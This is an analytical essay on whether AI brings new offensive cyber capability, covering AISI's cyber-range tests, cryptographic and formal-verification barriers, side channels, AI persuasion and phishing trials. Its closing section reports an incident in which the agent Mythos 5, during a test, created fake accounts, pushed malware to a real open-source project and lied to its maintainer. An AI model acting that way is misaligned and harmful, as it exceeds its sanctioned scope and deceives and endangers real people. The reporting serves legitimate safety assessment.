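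The network's software was last patched before September 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so any flaw that developers had fixed in between was still open. An attack that used one of these flaws would have failed against a company that patched promptly. It wouldn't necessarily have been less original, because finding a flaw independently takes the same work whether or not somebody else has reported it. It would be less original if the model had read about the flaw in training.

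AISI had switched off the safeguards that make public versions of the models refuse to help with attacks. This affects who can use the capability, not whether it exists. The lack of a security team matters more. The range had automatic endpoint protection, but a model could still run any number of noisy experiments. Experimental research is likely to be noisy because many experiments fail. A human team allowed to experiment freely for weeks would also find the work easier than a real intruder does.

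Some independent evidence suggests that the Astra models' progress hasn't extended to evading detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on its short tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tests of evading detection, the two models scored almost the same, at 52 and 51 per cent, although only one of them solved the Zero Energy challenge, and it did so every time.

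The Zero Energy network is small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old machines that most companies accumulate. A larger network would give a model more to search and more chances to get lost, but also more mistakes to exploit, since old machines and careless users are among the most common ways in. For an attacker who needs only one route, a small, tidy network is probably harder to break into than a typical large one.

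### How the NCSC read the result

The NCSC published its own response the same day, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, was more cautious than the title. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the results aren't proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He added that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

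Haigh still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. He noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and that the NCSC often sees organisations with poor security. Neither reason depends on the models being inventive. A model that can get through Zero Energy should have little trouble with an unpatched server and a reused password. He also expected models that anyone can download to reach a comparable level during 2027, because AISI has found that they lag the leading models by four to six months.

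This fits with the finding in the NCSC's annual review that AI had not made a new class of attack possible in any incident the NCSC had seen. Haigh's forecast is about how many organisations a model could break into without help, and a model could break into a great many using known methods. He also acknowledged that the advice he drew from the result, such as patching within hours, wasn't new. If he had believed that AI made a new class of attack possible, he would probably have recommended a new kind of defence as well.

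### Whether a human team could have done it

The human-team test determines whether the attack on Zero Energy counts as a new capability, but the press accounts of the technical report include no mention of a human team that tried it. Without that comparison, we have only indirect evidence.

The best evidence that the task was hard for people comes from the review. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC's reviewers found no complete route to the goal. Diario TI took this from another outlet's summary, so it is at best second-hand. Reviewing a design is also very different from attacking a working network, where an attacker can find mistakes the builders never intended. Real weaknesses can easily get past a review, as the router mistake got past AISI's own checks.

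There is more evidence that people could have reached the goal. CISA employs red teams, specialists who attack an organisation with its permission to test it. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that a team gained control of a whole Windows domain at each of two live organisations, one of which never noticed. AISI asked roughly the same of the models. Those networks may have been much easier to attack than Zero Energy. Still, people regularly achieve this kind of result with defenders present, so the burden of proof should be on anyone who claims that Zero Energy was beyond human attackers.

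The number of tokens used is weak evidence for the same conclusion. In AISI's pattern, an hour of human work corresponds to millions of tokens and a week's work to billions. GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 73.1 million tokens therefore suggests that Zero Energy would take an expert hours or days. That estimate may be far too low if the pattern came from older models and from tasks with known solutions. A newer model may need far fewer tokens for the same work, and an expert facing a network with no known way in might spend most of the time on ideas that fail.

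In April 2025 the training company Hack The Box ran a contest in which AI teams and 403 human teams attempted the same problems. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports that the AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges, about as well as the people, but that people did far better on the final multi-step challenges. That result is much too old to describe current models. The contest also had a deadline, so it shows who is faster but not what people could do with ample time.

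A fair comparison for Zero Energy would give several strong teams identical copies of the network, including the router mistake, the old patches and the missing Windows protections. They would start from the same machine with the same goal, and could use ordinary software but no AI. They would also need an offline library of technical documentation, because the models had effectively memorised much of it. If possible, nobody would tell them that a model had succeeded, since people search longer when they know a way in exists.

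The teams would also need much more time than the models took. Six specialists working for six months would cost $1.5 million, at the $500,000 a year each that Rodriguez and colleagues assumed. That is nearly 9,000 times the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run. If the teams got in after three weeks, the models would have made the attack faster and much cheaper. Testers should therefore record each team's progress at regular intervals, as well as whether it finished.

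Failure would be harder to interpret. If five such teams all failed, the chance that another equally good team would succeed could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With ten failures, it could still be as high as 26 per cent. To make a stronger case, testers would have to find out why the teams failed. A team that had the right idea but ran out of time would probably have succeeded if given longer. There would be much better evidence of a new capability if none of the teams had come close to the idea, and specialists who later saw the models' solution couldn't explain how anyone would have arrived at it.

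The current version of Zero Energy may already be unsuitable for this, because specialists could learn about the models' methods from the technical report. The next version would be more suitable if human teams attempted it before AISI published how any model had solved it.

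## Which technical barriers hold against any attacker

If defenders could rely on barriers that stop any attacker, however fast or inventive, it would matter much less whether AI brings new capability or only speed. The four that come closest are access control, cryptography, software proved correct, and physical isolation. Each guarantees something definite as long as certain assumptions are true, so attackers look for an assumption that is false.

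### What a permission check guarantees

A program can't read a file directly from the disk, because the processor lets only the kernel run the instructions that control hardware. The program has to send a request to the kernel, which identifies the user the program is running for, checks what that user may do with the file, and returns either the data or an error.

A correct access check stops an AI program just as it stops a person. The kernel compares the requester's identity with a list of who is allowed access, so the result is the same however intelligent the requester is and however often it asks. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson set out the three conditions this guarantee depends on: the check happens on every request, nobody can tamper with it, and its code is small enough for people to verify.

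Large operating systems do badly on the last condition. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and a memory-handling mistake in one of them may let an attacker skip the check or rewrite the list. Astra's attack on a hardened kernel exploited a flaw in code of this kind.

A check can also work correctly and still let an intruder through, because it enforces whatever permissions the administrators have set. Suppose a help-desk account can reset the password of a server's administrator, and the server holds the login data of someone who runs the whole network. An intruder with the help-desk account can then take over the network without bypassing any check. The usual remedy is "least privilege", giving each user and program only the permissions its job requires.

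Removing permissions can help a great deal or hardly at all. Suppose each of a company's 5,000 accounts can take over r others on average, spread at random. If r is below 1, an intruder who starts with one account can expect to end up with about 1/(1 − r), or two when r is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If r is 2, the intruder has about an 80 per cent chance of being able to take over about 4,000. Real permissions aren't random, but the example shows why a fairly small cut can close most routes. Finding a route takes little ingenuity, because free programs such as SpecterOps' BloodHound already map them. If no chain of permissions or flaws leads to the target, a more intelligent attacker won't find one.

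Attackers can also misuse a program that has more authority than they do. In a case the programmer Norm Hardy described in 1988, a compiler had permission to write in a directory that also held the company's billing records. A user told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The system allowed this because the compiler, unlike the user, had permission to write there. Security specialists call such a program a "confused deputy".

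Using stolen credentials, as the Irish attackers did, is a simpler way to get in, because a system can check a password but not who typed it. Phishing-resistant login methods make credentials harder to steal.

### Keys that nobody can guess

Encryption protects data that the attacker may already hold, so its security depends on how much computation is needed to recover the data without the key, not on a kernel blocking access. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 10¹³ years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. A machine a thousand times faster would still need 10¹⁰ years, and the defender could cancel that gain by adding ten bits to the key, so speed and scale alone don't threaten well-made encryption.

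A faster method than trying keys could invalidate this calculation, and for nearly all the encryption in use, nobody has proved that no such method exists. Public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret over an open line, depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. RSA would fail if someone could quickly find the prime factors of very large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a different problem that also seems hard. Cryptographers trust these schemes mainly because able people have attacked them for decades without success.

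In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could efficiently factor large numbers and compute discrete logarithms, the two problems that older public-key schemes rely on. Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to break those schemes, but *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) describes how the internet has begun to replace them. Agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes of communication with a common post-quantum method, compared with 64 bytes with a modern elliptic curve.

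The one-time pad is an old encryption method whose security doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve. The sender and receiver share a secret random key as long as the message, combine it with the message letter by letter, and never use it again. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the encrypted text then reveals nothing except the message's length. The same six encrypted letters decrypt to ATTACK with one key and DEFEND with another. Both keys are equally likely, so no amount of computing power or intelligence can help an attacker choose between them. But the two sides have to deliver a secret key as long as all their messages combined, which is impractical for most purposes. The protection also fails if they reuse a key. Soviet agencies reused some of their pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic.

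In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that an unreleased model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous assumption about the difficulty of a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Since 1999, computer scientists had assumed that the work needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables, even with the best method. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reports that Anthropic's model found its core algorithm without human input. Neither company's algorithm solves the puzzle faster in practice. Ryan Williams of MIT asked OpenAI whether encryption was affected, and said the company had checked and was reasonably confident that nothing broke.

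### The attack on lattices

Anthropic's work on lattices is the best-documented case of AI weakening the mathematics behind encryption in use. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and breaking the encryption roughly means finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Two American post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for setting up keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, depend on problems of this kind. Both use "structured" lattices, which have a repeating algebraic pattern that makes them more efficient. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers by unreleased Claude models, one of which describes a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern.

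Ryan (2026), of the security company Trail of Bits, writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the result does "not yet" break ML-KEM, ML-DSA or FN-DSA, the schemes he lists as potentially involved. The algorithm beats older methods only when the structured parts of the lattice are far larger than in any real system.

An algorithm can be much better in theory but useless in practice. As an invented example, let n be the size of the structured part. Suppose the old attack takes 2 to the power n/4 steps, and the new one takes 2 to the power 10(log₂ n)², which grows much more slowly.

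| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2⁶⁴ steps | 2⁶⁴⁰ steps |
| 1,024 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps |
| 4,096 | 2¹⁰²⁴ steps | 2¹⁴⁴⁰ steps |
| 16,384 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2¹⁹⁶⁰ steps |

In ML-KEM and ML-DSA, n is always 256. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) notes that stronger versions of the two standards use more structured parts of this size rather than larger parts, so the dramatic saving at large n doesn't apply to them directly. It estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions.

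The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is an independent panel of 21 researchers. Anthropic sent the results to several of them two weeks before publication, and Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic also released machine-checked proofs. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that Ryan told the Wall Street Journal such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target don't exist. That makes the attack hard to test by running it, but mathematicians can check the argument without a quantum computer.

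The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) takes its title from Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company and was talking about the danger to existing systems. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen the papers early, called the research very significant as mathematics but didn't think it affected the main cryptocurrencies, so the two can both be right. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, and says the key question is whether they will make real schemes any easier to break.

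Anthropic also reported that its models found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG counted this, together with other results in the papers, as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. Such failures would be more informative if laboratories also reported how much effort went into the attempts, as CIRG has asked them to do.

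### What lay behind the NSA's warning

Two days after the lattice papers, the National Security Agency (NSA), America's codebreaking and signals-intelligence agency, told the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. NSA (2026) said that frontier AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It did not name any company or scheme, or say how large the effect was.

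A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one in the lattice papers, according to the version of the Journal's report in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connected the warning with the lattice papers. They would have been a strange reason for it, because the NSA was urging people to adopt the schemes that the papers had made look slightly weaker.

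OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed this in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models in recent months, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, didn't affect the American post-quantum standards, and posed no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

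They haven't named the affected schemes either, but the remedy is to move to post-quantum standards, which mainly means replacing older public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves. That would do little for a weakness in AES, the cipher that encrypts most of the data itself, so the weaknesses are probably in one or more of the older methods.

Nobody outside knows how serious the advances are, and the possibilities vary widely. The best published general attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve needs about 2¹²⁸ steps. A new method that needed 2¹⁰⁰ would be 268 million times faster, but at 10¹⁸ steps a second it would still take about 40,000 years. At the same speed, a method that needed 2⁸⁰ would take two weeks. The NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", which doesn't rule out a narrower or later one.

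The companies' actions may be more informative than the official wording. They have brought forward the deadline for migrating their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish earlier. Migrating sooner is expensive, and they would have less reason to do it if the weaknesses were trivial. But quantum computers were already a good reason to migrate. Earlier in the year, the US government had moved its own deadline from 2035 to 2030, and a rule requiring new equipment for sensitive networks to use post-quantum algorithms was due to take effect on 1 January.

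The public evidence has had almost no independent checking. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that US agencies assessed the discoveries together with the companies that made them. Outside cryptographers can't test the results because the methods are secret. In Geller's (2026) *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They said this two days before the companies' statement, but it remained true afterwards, since a weakness can be far from a practical break.

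### Whether this is a new capability

Cryptography is a good test for new capability in the strict sense because it has a human baseline, which Zero Energy lacks. Strong teams, some with the budget of an intelligence agency, have tried for decades to break RSA and failed. If the withheld discoveries led to a practical attack on RSA or elliptic curves, that attack would be much better evidence that AI can do what skilled people can't than any simulated network has provided.

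Even then, some doubt would remain, because the best human codebreakers don't publish. In the 1970s, researchers at IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers that academics described only around 1990. Someone in a government agency may already know the weaknesses the laboratories found. The companies also credit the discoveries to researchers testing models, without saying how much of the reasoning the models did.

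We can judge the lattice algorithm better because it is public. Cryptographers had worried for years that the algebraic pattern in structured lattices might help an attacker, but nobody had published an attack that was this fast in theory. It seems fair to call the algorithm a new technique, the middle grade of novelty. It is good evidence that AI can find results in cryptanalysis that specialists wanted and hadn't found, though not that they couldn't have found them, and it has not let anyone break into anything. The same is true of the improved attacks that Mythos Preview found in July on HAWK, a signature scheme still under consideration as a standard, and on a shortened version of AES.

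A practical attack on an encryption scheme would do far more damage than an ordinary exploit. It would expose everyone who used the scheme at once, and anyone who learned the method could use it. Replacing the scheme would protect only future messages, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Some devices also have cryptography built into their hardware, which is hard to replace.

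CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If one scheme had a 5 per cent chance of failing within a decade and the other had a 20 per cent chance, the chance of both failing in that time would be 1 per cent, if the failures were independent. They may not be, because a model that can break one scheme might well be able to break the other.

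### Software with a proof

A formal proof covers every input a program could receive, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried, and a computer checks each step of the proof. In 2009 Australian researchers finished such a proof for seL4, a very small kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. They showed that the code does what its specification says, which rules out whole classes of flaws, including the memory errors behind many kernel exploits. Later proofs showed that a program running on seL4 can't read or change another program's data unless the system's configuration allows it.

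The access-control argument depends on a correct check, and these proofs show that at least one small kernel has one. In a test for DARPA, the US military's research agency, professional attackers were given full control of one compartment of an unmanned helicopter's computer, which ran on seL4. They couldn't break out of the compartment or disturb the flight.

The seL4 proofs assume that the processor works as its manual describes, that a few parts such as the start-up code are correct, and that attached devices don't bypass the kernel to write to memory. They don't cover information leaks through timing or the applications that run on the kernel, and they can't prevent an administrator from granting the wrong permissions. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three other systems whose developers had proved them correct. The bugs were in the specifications, the checking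 tools and the unproven code around the proven protocols. The researchers found none in the protocols themselves.

Recent mathematical results show that a proof can cover slightly less than people think. The program Lean checked OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis but confirmed a slightly weaker bound than the one in the paper, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. The weaker bound was still enough to disprove the hypothesis. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider pointed out that people still have to check that the statement proved in Lean means the same as the claim in the paper. In software, an attacker could exploit any difference between the specification and what the designers wanted.

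In *Weird Machines, Exploitability, and Provable Unexploitability* (2017), Thomas Dullien asked whether a program can stay safe after something has gone wrong inside it. A program normally moves between states that its designer intended. A flaw can push it into an unintended state, where it keeps processing input by rules that nobody designed. Dullien calls the result a "weird machine". An exploit is a program for that machine, which the attacker writes by choosing the input.

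Dullien compared two versions of a small server that stores secrets, each protected by a password, and let the attacker flip any single bit of the server's memory once. One version stored its entries as a chain in which each entry held the address of the next. By corrupting an address, the attacker could make the server treat his data as part of the chain and get other people's secrets. The other version used a simple list without addresses, and Dullien proved that the attacker could do little better than guess passwords. So good design can limit even an attacker who has already found a flaw. The proof applies to a tiny program and a single memory corruption, and it doesn't cover side channels or features that are unsafe by design.

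Proofs about software have stayed rare because they take so much work. The seL4 proof and its tools took about 20 person-years, and at that rate 30 million lines of ordinary kernel code would take about 70,000 person-years. AI may change this. According to Tamindir, OpenAI dates its disproof to 16 October and says the Lean check was complete the next day. If models become equally good at proofs about software, defenders could prove much more of it. They would still have to decide what to prove, and it is harder to write down everything a web browser should never do than to state a theorem.

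### What the machine gives away

A proof about a computer applies only to a model of it. A real computer also takes time, uses power, and gives off heat and radio waves. An attack that learns secrets from these effects is called a side-channel attack. Spectre, which uses the timing of memory accesses to reveal secrets, is one of the most serious examples.

In the simplest case, a program compares a password with the correct one character by character and stops at the first mistake. There are about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ possible eight-character passwords if each character comes from a set of 95. But a guess with the right first character takes slightly longer to fail, so by timing each guess, an attacker can find the characters one at a time in at most 760 guesses (8 × 95). Programmers prevent this by making the comparison always take the same time.

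Speed and scale help an attacker more with side channels than against the encryption itself. If a correct letter adds a nanosecond to the measured time and random delays vary by about a microsecond, the attacker needs on the order of a million measurements to detect it. An automated attacker can collect them easily unless the system limits the number of attempts. Finding a new side channel depends more on the quality of the attacker's thinking, because the attacker has to notice that some physical effect carries information nobody thought to protect. An AI system with a superhuman understanding of hardware might find many such channels.

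Physical effects can also change what a computer stores. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of some memory chips could flip bits in neighbouring rows, and a year later Google's researchers used this "Rowhammer" effect to take control of a machine. The attack needed no bug in the program, because the hardware had broken an assumption that the program's security depended on. An attacker with physical access to the machine has still more options. In 2008 a team at Princeton recovered encryption keys from memory chips that held their contents for a short time after the power went off.

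### Machines with no connection

If a computer is disconnected from every network, an outsider can't send it commands and see what they do. This removes the quick feedback that both human attackers and AI systems depend on. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA wants operators to isolate and monitor systems whose cryptography they can't fix immediately.

An isolated computer still needs data and updates to be useful, and somebody has to carry them in. Stuxnet, the program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2010, probably entered the plant on USB drives. Its developers couldn't control it once it was inside, so they had to predict what it would find. A very capable AI system might make better predictions, but it would need accurate information about the plant.

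Attackers can also get around technical barriers through suppliers. In *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn that organisations that seem independent may share the same software, models and update channels. An attacker who compromises the shared source can reach all of them, including systems the attacker could never connect to directly.

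Getting data out is harder still. Researchers in Israel showed in 2016 that a program already on a disconnected computer could send data to a nearby phone by changing the cooling fan's speed, at up to 900 bits an hour. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would take 17 minutes, but a gigabyte of files would take about a thousand years. Other channels are faster, but all need a receiver within range. For data that only has to travel one way, some operators use a data diode, a link with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. Nothing can travel back along it, because the sensor can't send light.

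### Limits and costs

A few of these barriers hold against any attacker: a properly used one-time pad, a one-way link, and a permission check proved correct, within the model that the proof describes. A more intelligent attacker has an advantage only in finding ways around them, such as a stolen password, a careless administrator or a side channel that the proof left out.

Most of the security people rely on makes attacks harder without ruling them out. Public-key cryptography and AES make them so hard that faster guessing is hopeless, but nobody can prove that a much better method doesn't exist. Operating systems, browsers and network settings that haven't been proven secure are far easier to attack, and Astra has already got past some of the better ones. Difficulty alone can still protect a system, since an attack that would take longer than the age of the universe is impossible in practice.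 But a new idea may make the attack easier without warning, whereas a security proof fails only if one of its assumptions is wrong.

So even if AI systems become much more inventive than people, their ability to find new attacks will improve much more in some areas than in others. They could gain the most in cryptographic mathematics, undiscovered side channels, and the enormous amount of code that nobody has proved correct. Making proofs easier to produce would reduce the amount of unproved code, but many machines would still run it because their owners are slow to replace old software.

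## Whether AI can manipulate the people who hold access

Even a correct access check lets an attacker in if someone with the right permissions does what the attacker asks. An attacker who can't find a flaw in the software can instead look for a person who will type a password into a fake login page, reset a colleague's account, pay an invoice or accept a change to a program. That person is like the compiler in Norm Hardy's story, which had permissions that the user running it lacked.

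Whom the attacker has to deceive matters a great deal. A company has many staff, who deal with strangers all day, and a mistake by any one of them may be enough to give the attacker access. The maintainers of shared software work outside the target, often as volunteers, and decide which changes go into programs that thousands of organisations may use. A project may have only one maintainer, and the job includes reading strangers' code critically. The operators of an AI system decide what it may connect to and which of its actions to approve, so a model that needed more access to finish a task could try to persuade them to grant it.

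### Persuasion in live conversation

The largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders measured changes in opinions and donations, not whether people gave up access. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or AISI. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with an AI system or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking with an AI or a person.

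The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems beat that by another 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After that, they moved opinions 9.7 points, still 4.1 less than the AI systems did.

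In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 fundraisers from a firm that had collected for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6p compared with a neutral chat, and the model raised it by 21.3p.

The AI systems' advantage in changing opinions seems to come mostly from writing speed. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. Under these limits, the systems also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

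So AI was faster in these conversations, but there was little sign that it understood people better. It is unclear whether a better-equipped human team could have kept up, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting and didn't let persuaders type while waiting for a reply. Several people with a library of prepared answers might have done much better. In email or code review, an attacker can take a day over each reply, so a skilled person can include as many claims as a model would. The measured advantage might largely disappear there against a single target, though AI would still save labour against thousands.

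### From opinions to passwords

Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that AI has much room to outperform trained people, predicted that it would not be much better at persuading people to act against their own interests. These experiments barely test that prediction. Participants gave up nothing by agreeing with a policy and very little by giving away part of an unexpected £1, whereas an employee who hands over a password breaks a rule and may lose a job. The participants had also agreed to a conversation, while an employee can delete an email after two seconds.

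Whether a request for access succeeds also tends to depend more on who is asking than on the quality of the argument. A thief posing as IT staff wants to avoid a debate, and a 294-word message full of facts about password resets might make the request look odd.

Other results apply better to hacking. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. A maintainer who reads a confident but false technical explanation is in a similar position until he tests the code. The effects on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. This would matter less to an intruder than to a political campaign, because an intruder may need someone's cooperation for only a minute.

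### Trials of AI-written phishing

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get someone to click a link, open a file or give up a password, and spear phishing tailors the message to the recipient. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues divided 101 people into four groups. Untargeted phishing emails got 12 per cent of recipients to click. Emails by human experts and fully automated emails each got 54 per cent, and automated emails with some human help got 56 per cent. The automated tool gathered public information about each person and produced an accurate profile in 88 per cent of cases.

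Despite the tie between experts and AI, their true rates could differ by roughly 28 percentage points in either direction if each group had about 25 people. The results had already appeared in a preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), so they are older than the journal's date suggests.

A widely repeated figure may come from the same study. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites Microsoft as finding that people are 4.5 times more likely to click on AI-generated phishing than on traditional phishing. The ratio of 54 to 12 is exactly 4.5. If the figure does come from that study, it compares tailored messages with untargeted ones, and the human experts' tailored messages did just as well as the AI's.

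Hoxhunt, a company that sells training against phishing, has compared AI with its own team of professional attackers since 2023. Its *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* reports that AI's performance relative to the professionals improved by 55 per cent in two years. But people were not clicking on AI-written messages more often than before. According to Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025), AI's success rate fell slightly, from 2.9 to 2.78 per cent, while the professionals' rate fell from 4.2 to 2.25 per cent. AI may still have improved, if recipients had become harder to deceive and only the AI-written messages kept pace.

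The newest trial is also the least favourable to AI. Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026) describes a test by German and French researchers on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. Their system searched for each employee's email address, collected public information about the person's work and interests, and had a language model write a message. Phishing Tackle, a security-training company, reports click rates of 4.1 per cent for generic messages written by people, 3.7 per cent for generic messages written by a model, 10.0 per cent for the automated tailored messages, and 24.2 per cent for messages that people tailored by hand for 100 recipients.

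| Trial | Expert or hand-tailored messages | AI-written messages |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2023 | 14% | 11% |
| Hoxhunt, March 2023 | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Hoxhunt, November 2024 | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Hoxhunt, March 2025 | 2.25% | 2.78% |
| Heiding and colleagues, first published 2024 | 54% | 54% |
| TU Braunschweig, published 2026 | 24.2% | 10.0% |

The IBM figures come from SecurityWeek. Rates from different trials aren't comparable because the messages and recipients differed, but within individual trials, AI's results ranged from less than half as good as people's to slightly better. With only 100 recipients, the true rate for the hand-tailored messages in Braunschweig could be from about 17 to 34 per cent, still well above 10 per cent. Those recipients may not have been typical of the staff, though, and newer models might close the gap.

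The automated system had the advantage in volume. At a click rate of 10 per cent, messages to all 7,741 employees would produce about 770 clicks, compared with 24 from the hand-tailored messages. Nobody would have to research the recipients.

These messages seem to work because they use information about the recipient, which a person could also look up. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 AI-written emails and found them less suspicious when they were more personal and came from a more credible sender. Seven of the ten most suspicious emails were weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten least suspicious.

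### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea places people in remote technology jobs at Western companies under false identities. These workers earn wages and can gain access to their employers' systems. The employer gives them accounts and credentials, so they don't have to defeat any access controls.

CSIS calls the group behind this work, known as Jasper Sleet or Famous Chollima, the most intensive case study of AI use in such schemes. Its members alter photographs to create personas, use deepfakes to hide their faces in video interviews, and manage several accounts with AI messaging tools. Coding assistants then help them work three or four jobs at once. North Koreans were getting such jobs with stolen identities and paid accomplices before these tools existed, so AI has mainly let each worker hold more of them. CSIS credits the operation with about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in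 2025. That is close to common estimates of North Korea's total cryptocurrency theft that year, most of which came from a single theft from the exchange Bybit, so the figure is a poor measure of what remote workers earned.

Live deepfakes are a stronger candidate for a new capability. Without AI, a skilled impostor can pose as someone the victim has never met, but can hardly appear on a video call with the face and voice of a colleague the victim knows. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of an earlier email, but the call convinced them. Criminals have also stolen large sums by impersonating executives in emails alone, so a team without AI might have stolen the money by targeting another employee or using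 a better pretext.

### The attempt on a software maintainer

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a real open-source program, though no one had told it to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. The models had internet access, and their developers' safeguards against hacking were turned off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

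The worst sequence began after Mythos 5 failed to solve the task as intended. An error in the instructions had made the intended route appear off limits. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the model noticed a machine in the test network contacting GitHub, a site where developers share code. It then looked for a project whose software it thought the machine downloaded. It chose myNetwork, a network-scanning program that had nothing to do with the test, so even a successful attack would not have helped the model.

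The agent used an account named miraholt31 to submit an update with hidden malware. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student, spotted the malware and posted a warning. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent then altered the code, claimed it had accidentally left the malicious part in after private testing, and kept urging the maintainer to accept the update. The agent also used a second account to pose as a German engineer named Lena Brandt, who said she had reviewed the change and found it useful. The Record adds that the agent timed its endorsements to look like independent opinions.

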